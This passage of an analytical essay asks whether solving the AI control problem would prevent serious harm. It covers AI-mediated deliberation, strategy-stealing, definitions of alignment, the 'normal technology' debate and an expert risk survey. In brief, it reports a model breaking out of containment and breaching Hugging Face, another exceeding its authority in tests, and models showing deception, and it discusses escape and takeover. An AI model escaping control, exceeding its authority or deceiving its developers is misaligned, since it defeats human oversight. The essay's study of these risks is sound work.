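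The first step is nearly true by definition, and solving the control problem guarantees the second. The third is much less certain. Chan discusses it when considering the hardest question in the Onus story, who should control the AGI. Onus could ask the AGI to find the most legitimate body and work out how to hand over power. The AGI could also protect itself from thieves in the meantime, so nobody would need to hurry.

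Chan replies that people would distrust any plan that came from Onus or its AGI, since the origin of a good idea often matters to people, even if perhaps it shouldn't. The AGI might win people over, but Chan doubts that honest argument can persuade everyone who matters, and rejects deception even for a good cause. Such distrust seems reasonable, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. If a machine convinced the public, that would therefore be weak evidence that its plan was good.

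Chan also doubts that the AGI could give Onus much more time. To stop a government from seizing it, the AGI would probably have to use or credibly threaten violence, and after the first use of force, Onus would find the next easier to justify. This may be too pessimistic, since Onus could try to bargain instead. One commenter on *Alignment is not enough* expects governments to compete to host the AGI in return for its benefits. That might avoid violence, but the AGI would then go to the quickest bidder, and Chan wanted the public to decide who had it.

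Timing is a difficulty for delegation to AI more generally. AI may not be able to solve these problems until it is highly capable, and by then the problems will have arrived. However, AI will not gain all its abilities at once, and it might learn to find flaws in software or draft good laws years before it could replace an army. Slow harms, such as a shortage of experienced workers, would also leave time to use AI to address them. The difficulty is most serious for sudden dangers, such as a coup by a group whose AI is a few months ahead of everyone else's.

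### From a good plan to a working one

Designing a remedy often takes less time than agreeing on one. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, critics asked whether the existing system was unfair to older people and ignored medical urgency. It took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation to produce a new formula, which weighed ten factors and was widely praised by doctors and patient groups. AI could have suggested a formula in minutes, but patients and doctors would still have needed to argue about whose claims should count for more.

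Suppose a treaty takes 3 months to draft and 33 months to negotiate and ratify. If AI drafted it instantly, the process would still take 33 months. To save much more time, AI would have to help people agree.

Whether rivals adopt a remedy also depends on who gains from it. The 100 people with obedient assistants would all gain from an enforced rule, and AI could help them a lot by drafting the rule, watching for cheats and collecting fines. A would-be dictator would lose from a rule that kept his army independent, so he would have his own AI look for ways around it. If someone else's AI produced a better rule, he would have his AI look for ways around that too. Delegation therefore works better against harms that nobody wants than against harms that benefit somebody powerful.

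### Helping people agree

Some evidence suggests that AI can help people agree, at least in small groups. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The system is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

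In a typical session, about five people each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then wrote many possible statements for the group. Another predicted how each person would rank the statements, and the system combined the predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election. The participants then ranked the top statements and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write new versions. The participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two times in three.

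Tessler, Bakker and colleagues also compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. They trained one randomly chosen member of each group and promised that person a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

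The change in people's views matters more here. Groups were less divided after deliberating through the machine, but not after exchanging opinions without a mediator. The machine also did not just side with the majority. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, its first statements gave minority views weight in proportion to the minority's size, and its revised statements gave them more than that.

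The machine ran on an early language model called Chinchilla, and current models would probably write better statements. But a better model would not remove all the limits. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a later study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not show participants what the AI could produce, so good experiences might change their minds. Still, the result gives some support to Chan's prediction about mistrust. If sceptics stay away, the people who reach agreement will not represent everyone the agreement affects.

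Participants' time is another limit. A mediator such as the Habermas Machine can combine thousands of opinions, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save a lot of time, but someone who sends a representative may not change their own mind, and the representatives' agreement might then mean little to the people they represent.

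Some critics doubt that agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, since Habermas did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. This is a fair warning about design, but a mediator need not hide disagreement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that a mediator could instead write a statement of where a group agrees and where it still differs, which people could use to prepare for a vote or a negotiation.

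A more serious problem for delegation is that the Habermas Machine relies on people to give their real opinions. A company negotiating over a tax has more reason to lie than participants in an experiment do. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that people might learn to manipulate the result after using such a system repeatedly, and that nobody knows whether they would take part in good faith when the political stakes were real. Solving the control problem could make this worse, because an obedient assistant would help its principal find the false opinion that would move the group's statement furthest in the principal's favor.

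Tessler, Evans and colleagues regard mediation between states as even more speculative. The parties would have to agree to use AI before they started, and might use it only for an early draft. So there is evidence that AI can help willing people find common ground on public questions, but not yet that it could do the same for rivals who each hope to win.

### Copying a rival's strategy

People who cannot reach agreement with their rivals might be able to keep up with them instead. The case for this is called the strategy-stealing argument, after a proof about certain games in which moving first is never a disadvantage. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then "steal" that strategy by copying it. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

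In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applies the idea to competition with misaligned AI. He assumes that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use a comparable one to gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can decide later how to use. He needed this assumption for an argument by Jessica Taylor, which supposes that people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 percent. The people can divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI. If every group copies the AI's strategy, together they should end up with about 99 percent of the influence.

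If people solved the control problem, the same reasoning would apply to human rivals. A dictator's AI would serve him no better than other people's systems served them. A group with a tenth of the world's resources could expect to keep about a tenth of the world's influence, whether its members were kind or cruel. This is the most direct answer to the fear that people will gradually lose their influence, and it does not require everyone to cooperate.

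But people can keep their share of influence and still end up worse off. Each of the 100 people with obedient assistants would keep exactly 1 percent of the group's influence, yet all of them would be worse off than if nobody had acted.

People also cannot copy a strategy without the resources it needs. Suppose one household earns 50 units a year from work and owns nothing, while another earns 50 from work and 100 from property. The first household has 25 percent of their combined income. If AI made both households' work worthless, the first household's share would fall to zero. An excellent adviser could tell it to buy robots, but it would have no money to buy them. Strategy-stealing therefore helps people who own property much more than people whose influence comes from their work. The first household might still use its vote to get a share of the robots' income, but its position would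 then depend on political institutions again.

### The conditions for copying

Christiano presented strategy-stealing as an assumption for the sake of argument, and he listed many ways it could fail. The main ones appear below as conditions, with how far solving the control problem would help to meet each.

| Condition | How it could fail | Would control help? |
|---|---|---|
| People can aim AI at complicated goals as easily as simple ones | Goals that are easy to check, such as profit, are easier to train for | Yes, this is largely the control problem |
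| Institutions can pursue complicated goals too | Companies and ministries pursue what they can measure | Only indirectly |
| People survive, and stay able to decide what they want | A rival attacks or manipulates them | Partly, through better defences |
| Good arguments are available for everyone's values | Some values are easier to argue for than others | No |
| Nobody gains by threatening to destroy things | Some groups have less to lose | No |
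| All groups find it equally easy to work together | Simple goals are easier to unite around | Partly |
| People care about long-run influence as much as their rivals do | They spend their resources on the present | No |

The condition about threats is particularly hard to meet. Suppose two equally strong groups expect to divide 100 units evenly. One announces that unless it gets 80, it will start a war that destroys everything. If the other group believes this, it will probably accept 20 rather than end up with nothing. It could make the same threat only if people believed it was willing to destroy everything, and a group that cares about what happens to the world will find it difficult to convince them of that.

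Controlled AI might help the careful group by letting it commit in advance to never giving in to threats. A threat is of little use against a group that has visibly made surrender impossible. But the reckless group could first have its own AI commit to carrying out the threat, and if both commitments held, there would be a war.

The last condition concerns saving. Suppose two groups each start with 100 units. One reinvests everything and grows by 5 percent a year, while the other spends some of its income on its people's comfort and grows by 4 percent. After a century, the second group will have only about 28 percent of their combined total. It could have kept up by postponing comfort, but many of its members would have died before enjoying it. People have good reasons to care about the present, and to the extent that they do, they will fall behind rivals who don't. Christiano suggests in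 his post that this might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics.

He also worries that people will not understand or care about the long-term future, and that AI will give them new opportunities to spoil it. For example, they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed wise at the time. Being able to control AI would not prevent this, because they would be choosing to give up control.

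### Whether an obedient system would compete well

In the discussion under Christiano's post, Wei Dai argues that people make many more mistakes than an ideal strategist would. A system that obeys its user even when the user is mistaken will therefore do worse for that user than one that understands the user's deeper goals and plans how to achieve them. For example, a user who doesn't understand a rival's complicated strategy would never tell the system to copy it. Dai concludes that there is a basic tension between deferring to people and competing successfully.

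Christiano replies that users would not have to choose the strategy themselves. They could give an instruction more like "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" than "start a car company", and a system could follow it with all its skill. Dai answers that Christiano had earlier described much narrower aims, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. In Dai's view, Christiano uses narrow aims to argue that the system is safe and broad ones to argue that it is competitive. Christiano says that the narrow aims were part of training methods, and that the system people eventually used would serve what they would want after reflection.

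This reply probably keeps Christiano's view consistent, but it requires a demanding form of control. A system that only books appointments is easy to check, but it will not protect its user's economic position. A system told to gain influence by any lawful means may take thousands of steps that its user cannot follow, so the user has to trust it to know what they would have approved of. The student who wants an essay tonight but enrolled to learn to write presents the same difficulty, except that here the system may be managing everything the user owns. Strategy-stealing becomes much more plausible if solving the control problem includes solving this difficulty. If it means only that systems follow instructions, people could lose influence by giving poor ones.

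### Dealing with control first

Someone who accepts all these criticisms can still argue that control should come first. If a system more capable than its makers prevented them from turning it off, no later election or law could put that right. Most other harms are less urgent because people would still be able to respond to them. A country whose sellers' algorithms have raised prices can change its competition law, and a graduate who has spent two years looking for a job can still have a good career.

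The argument that controlled AI could fix the remaining problems works well for high prices, sycophancy and most job losses, but it is weaker for seizures of power. Chan thinks that if the US government got hold of an AGI, people would probably be unable to take it back. A ruler with a perfectly obedient army might be as hard to remove as an AI that disobeys humans. Loss of control was supposed to differ from other harms because it can't be undone, but the same may be true of seizures of power. A plan to deal with them afterwards may therefore start too late.

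Chan therefore wants more people to work now on who should control an aligned AGI, and names some evidence that would make this work seem less urgent. For example, leading companies might broaden their boards to represent the public, or commit to a plan, checked by outsiders, for handing the AGI over. Chan assumes from the start that a reliable method of control exists, so discovering one is not part of this evidence.

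### The largest gain may still be too small

Control can be the most important problem without being the only one. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe from lost control and, if people avoid that, a 5 percent chance of one from other causes. The chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent, so the total risk is 14.5 percent.

| What people achieve | Risk from lost control | Risk from other causes, if control holds | Total risk |
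|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem solved | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Only the other causes removed | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Only control solved | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Only control solved, and obedient systems make other dangers worse | 0% | 8% | 8% |

Solving the control problem lowers the total risk by 9.5 percentage points, about twice as much as removing all the other causes would. Even if obedient systems raised the other risk to 8 percent, the total would still be 6.5 points lower than before. The other risk would have to reach 14.5 percent to cancel the benefit. But a 5 percent chance of catastrophe is still very large, so on these figures solving the control problem is not enough.

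Delegation and strategy-stealing are reasons to expect the remaining 5 percent risk to fall once people have solved the control problem. If controlled AI helped to prevent four fifths of the other catastrophes, only 1 percent would remain, and many people would call that nearly sufficient. But obedient armies and reckless rivals could raise the risk. With different starting figures, the other causes could also matter more than the control problem. If the risk were 1 percent from lost control and 10 percent from other causes, the total would be 10.9 percent, and solving the control problem would reduce it only to 10 percent.

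Additional effort is also not always best spent on the larger risk. In the original example, suppose a foundation has enough money either to cut the risk from lost control from 10 to 9 percent, or to cut the other risk from 5 to 3 percent because few people have worked on it. The first choice lowers the total risk from 14.5 to about 13.6 percent, and the second lowers it to 12.7 percent. The foundation should then spend its money on the other causes, even if it believes control is the more important problem.

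## The dispute over how narrowly to frame AI risk

The first premise of the argument that control is not enough defines control as a system serving its principal. A critic can object that the conclusion depends on this narrow definition. If solving the control problem meant building AI that served everyone, then coups, inflated prices and the poverty of displaced workers would show that the problem was still unsolved, and solving it would be enough to prevent harm.

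Other critics think the control problem already gets too much attention, and that some of that attention should go to the harm AI does now and to the organisations that build and use it.

### An argument that changes its meaning

An optimist might argue that a company that has worked out how to align its AI will certainly do so, because an unaligned superintelligence would kill the company's own staff along with everyone else. Aligned AI would then run the economy for the benefit of humanity, so people might lose their jobs and bargaining power but would no longer need them.

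The argument uses "aligned" in two senses. Fear of death gives the company a reason to build a system that will not turn against it, but no reason to build one that looks after strangers in another country, because a system that served only the company would remove the fear completely. The claim about the economy, however, requires a system that serves everybody.

If we use the narrow meaning throughout, the economic problem becomes a problem about power. The people whose AI won the race would control most of the economy, and everyone else would live on what they chose to share. They might choose well, for example by letting every person vote on what the AI should do, or by using their obedient AI to help build a second system with good values and then handing the economy over to it. But the rest of humanity would still depend on their decision. If we use the broad meaning throughout, the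 economic problem disappears, but the company's fear no longer explains why anyone would build such a system.

Until the AI race is over, voters, regulators and company boards can still influence who gets ahead and who will be able to overrule the winner, so it makes sense to worry about who wins. The argument that this worry is pointless applies only after the race. At that point, a winner with good intentions need not share power, and might do harm by sharing it with someone worse, while nobody could force a winner with bad intentions to share.

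### Reasons to keep the definition narrow

A narrow definition of AI risk covers failures that people can recognise without agreeing about ethics. Two engineers who vote for opposite parties can agree that a system deleted files it was told to keep. They might never agree on whether it acted in humanity's interests, so they would struggle to test for that or tell when they had fixed the problem.

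Solving the narrow problem also takes different people from solving the others. Researchers can find out whether a model deceives its developer, but they have no special authority to decide who should own the model or how to tax its profits. Calling all of these problems "alignment" suggests that a laboratory could solve them. A system that follows instructions is also probably easier to build than one with good values, since its developers don't have to work out what good values are. If developers are more likely to build the obedient kind, people need a term for succeeding only at that.

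Both sides worry that the word "aligned" will falsely reassure people. If Onus, the company in Chan's thought experiment, announced an "aligned" AGI, people who took the word to mean "good" would assume the company's certificate covered much more than it does. That is a reason to use the word narrowly and to say that one is doing so. A defender of the broad definition can answer that the public will hear "good" whatever specialists decide, so specialists should save the word for systems that deserve it. Neither side can be sure how people will understand the word. Asking the question in Korinek and Balwit's title, *Aligned with Whom?*, would prevent most of the confusion under either definition.

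A better argument for the broad definition concerns what researchers aim at. If the field works only on obedience, it may succeed, and a few people would then have perfectly obedient AI before anyone had thought about the rest of the problem. Researchers who aimed from the start at systems that respected everyone they affected might produce something safer.

### Whether the broad definition solves the problem

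Suppose four conditions must hold for AI to go well: systems do what their principals intend, the principals have decent aims, other people have some protection, and rivals can make agreements. The narrow definition of alignment covers only the first condition. The broad definition covers all four, so solving alignment would be enough by definition. However, the work required is the same under either definition, and the broad one does not help anyone decide what to do first.

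The broad definition does more than rename the problem if developers treat it as a plan for what to build. A system that gave weight to everyone's interests would do some of what laws and institutions do now. It would refuse to help a general plan a coup, and it might refuse to keep prices high. Somebody would still have to decide what the system should do when people's interests conflict, and Korinek and Balwit's more modest standard of social alignment leaves those cases open.

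It also needs nearly everyone to adopt such systems. In the example of the 100 people with assistants, each action gains its user 10 units and costs each of the others 0.2. Suppose 60 people have considerate assistants, which refuse to take the action, and 40 have obedient ones. Each of the 40 gains 10 and loses 7.8 to the other 39, ending with 2.2. Each of the 60 ends with −8. Everyone is better off than when all 100 acted and each ended with −9.8, but people with considerate assistants do worse than people with obedient ones, and any of them could gain 10 by switching. To stop them switching, a government would need something like the tax or penalty that would have stopped the obedient assistants from taking the action in the first place.

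So the objection to the first premise only partly succeeds. Anyone can define the control problem broadly enough that solving it would prevent all serious harm. But they then have to explain how to solve the parts this definition adds, and research on making AI do what its principals intend does not show how.

### Harms that alignment research leaves out

Snoswell (2023), in an article for The Conversation, argues that alignment, however it is defined, is the wrong way to frame AI safety. Snoswell objects that alignment researchers pursue vague aims, such as "provably beneficial" systems or the prevention of human extinction, which a superintelligent AI could meet while still doing immense harm. Snoswell also argues that safety involves more than machines and software, citing exploitative labour practices, the misappropriation of data and environmental damage.

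These examples extend the usual list of remaining harms because they come from making and running AI systems rather than from what the systems do. A data centre uses the same electricity whether or not its model is obedient. If a company trained a model on artists' work without their permission, ensuring that the model does what the company intends would not help the artists. These harms and many of their remedies are familiar from other industries, but solving the control problem would not provide those remedies.

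Snoswell also argues that treating alignment as a technical problem lets technologists decide which risks and values count, when public debate and democratic institutions should decide. This is a strong objection to the broad definition, which would have engineers build a theory of the good into their products. It is weaker against the narrow definition, which leaves the choice of aims to other people. In practice, though, those people may be the engineers' employers, and Snoswell's worry would then apply to them. He complains that talk of alignment presents AI companies as guardians against rogue machines when the companies themselves may be doing harm.

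Defenders of work on control can reply that concern for future dangers need not reduce concern for present ones, and that Snoswell offers no evidence that it has. His comparison with Pascal's wager, in which the mere possibility of heaven and hell justifies belief in God, fits only if the chance of disaster is tiny, whereas Carlsmith's estimate, which may be wrong, is more than 10 percent by 2070. Alignment has also helped with some present harms, since developers use it to make chatbots less abusive and less biased.

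The defenders' case has grown stronger since 2023, when Snoswell could fairly write that alignment research tended to concern hypothetical systems. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model that had just broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Loss of control is now one of the existing harms that Snoswell wants addressed first, though the harm so far is much smaller than the disasters alignment researchers fear.

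### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that people worry too much about misalignment, but for different reasons, which they set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that society will take decades to absorb it, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

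Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly define misalignment narrowly, as a system acting against the intent of its developer or user. They argue that such a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because organisations do not hand important decisions to an untested machine. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let a similar system run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some leading models have shown signs of deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining a model's internals and using AI to help detect the deception.

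Events in 2026 partly support this account. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model went beyond its authority in internal tests, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But the Hugging Face breach also happened during testing, so it is not always safe for a system to fail in a test. The robot example also depends on the robot failing openly, so it does little to address Bostrom's worry that a system capable of strategic planning might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending.

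Narayanan and Kapoor are just as doubtful that alignment can prevent misuse. A criminal who wants to steal passwords might have a model collect public information about a company's staff and then write each of them a persuasive email. Neither task is harmful in itself. The model has no information showing whether the emails are for marketing or theft, because only the criminal's own software connects the tasks. A developer could have complete control of the model and want it to refuse criminals, yet still fail to stop this one. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters, safer browsers and staff training, and they expect the same defences to limit the damage from a misaligned system.

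If they are right, most of the serious harm from AI will come from people and organisations that use it to advance their own interests. Their examples include mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations, the decline of the free press and greater concentration of power. They compare these to the harsh working conditions and inequality of the Industrial Revolution. They think such harms are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Their view therefore strongly supports the claim that control would not prevent serious societal harm, but gives little support to the claim that controlled AI could end humanity.

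### The replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are now two years old, and AI may be adopted faster than electricity was if it can do some of the reorganising itself.

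AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough to reduce the risk. "Control" here has a narrower meaning, close to the restraints Bostrom describes, such as confining a system or watching what it does. A person could agree with AI Futures Project that restraints will fail against a superintelligence and still think that full control, if anyone achieved it, would leave serious harms.

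Fast adoption would also make those remaining harms worse. A country with 40 years to adjust to the loss of office work could retrain people and change its taxes, but with only four years it might do neither, even if every AI system stayed under human control. So the critics who expect AI to be most disruptive have at least as much reason as Narayanan and Kapoor to care about the harms that control would not prevent. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, calls for urgent progress on both governance and alignment.

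The reply also suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it is not evidence against the essay, and people can also have motives for believing in disaster.

AI Futures Project also rejects the claim that some risks are "speculative" and deserve lower priority. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and later measurements removed the uncertainty. A 10 percent risk of nuclear war is different, because no measurement taken today would reveal whether the war will happen.

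The distinction is real, but a risk is not smaller because it is speculative. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that misalignment can never cause a catastrophe, and a 50 percent chance that it has a 20 percent probability of causing one. The overall risk is 10 percent, the same as the risk of war. But research is more valuable for the speculative risk, because it could show which of the two possibilities is true. This is a reason to study the question before taking costly measures, provided that researchers can answer it before the danger arrives.

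The framing matters most when governments choose measures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defending against a superintelligence would mean putting AI under central control, whereas defending against inequality and the abuse of power means spreading AI more widely. Governments cannot fully do both, though some policies, such as making companies more transparent, help in either case. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work. They prefer resilience, by which they mean preparing society to cope with whatever happens.

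Their essay does not argue against regulation in general. A review in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that the essay's argument does not extend to laws about harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage.

### How 272 experts rated the risks

Official lists usually treat loss of control as one danger among several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control under malfunctions. A larger classification from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sorts most of the 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks into 24 kinds, one of which is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Neither list shows how much each risk matters.

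Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about MIT's 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The study ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations continued as they were, and once assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

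The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by misalignment. The last two columns show the average chance of a catastrophe.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Current practices | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
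| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

Experts rated concentrated power as more severe on average than loss of control, but they thought misalignment was nearly as likely to cause a catastrophe. The one-point gap in likelihood is too small to be meaningful, since the range of uncertainty for concentrated power runs from 12 to 25 percent. Average severity can also hide the worst outcomes. A risk with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe (level 5) and a 75 percent chance of minor harm (level 2) averages only 2.75, below a risk that is certain to do substantial harm (level 3). The last two columns are more useful to someone who cares mainly about catastrophes.

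When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8 percent included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 percent included power centralization, and no risk came close to a majority.

The experts also disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about where to act. They gave the most responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI, and much less to users and the public, whom they thought most exposed to harm. Saeri and colleagues argue that measures by the businesses and people who use AI would be too late or too small to prevent the most severe harms. But MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the guardrails developers put on models may not be enough for problems caused by competition or by replacing workers, which may also need competition policy and labour protections.

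### Reading the rankings

Press reports made the results sound more definite than they were. Axios reported a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm "that could kill millions". But the study counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something like the worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert who put 20 points on catastrophe might have been thinking of a cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in losses but no deaths.

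The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures, because they did not ask about the combined chance and the catastrophes are probably related. For example, a single attack with a weapon that AI had designed could count as both a dangerous capability and a use of weapons. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85 percent. If all the risks overlapped completely, the combined chance would be no higher than that of the largest, about 22 percent.

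The overlap makes it especially hard to separate loss of control from other risks. "Dangerous capabilities", at the top of the list, covers mass harm caused by malicious people, misaligned systems or a simple failure. "Competitive dynamics" is a risk partly because competitors may rush to release unsafe systems, which control might prevent. The definition of misalignment that Saeri and colleagues used includes both the broad and narrow meanings in dispute, since it covers systems that breach ethical standards as well as systems that go against what their designers or users want. An expert could have counted an obedient system that served a cruel government under that heading, or left it out.

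The choice of experts may also have affected the results. They specialise in AI risks, and people who choose that work, or volunteer for a survey about it, may be unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues cite research that found specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than people with a good record in forecasting do. Different groups also rated different risks, which may explain part of any difference in the ratings. Misalignment was an area of expertise for 125 of the experts, power centralization for 80 and environmental harm for only 34.

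According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, the survey asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk. One participant asked whether this meant all such harm or only harm that would not have happened without AI, which the wording leaves unclear. The distinction matters to anyone who thinks that fraud and inequality come from people and would exist without AI.

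The survey is good evidence that specialists in AI risk do not regard misalignment as the only serious danger, or even as clearly the largest one before 2030. It is much weaker evidence about human survival, because its top category includes both a financial loss of $100 billion and extinction. The experts also were not asked to assume that the control problem had been solved. To learn how much harm they think would remain, a researcher would have to ask them the same questions again and tell them to assume that every highly capable system had a certificate like the one at Onus.
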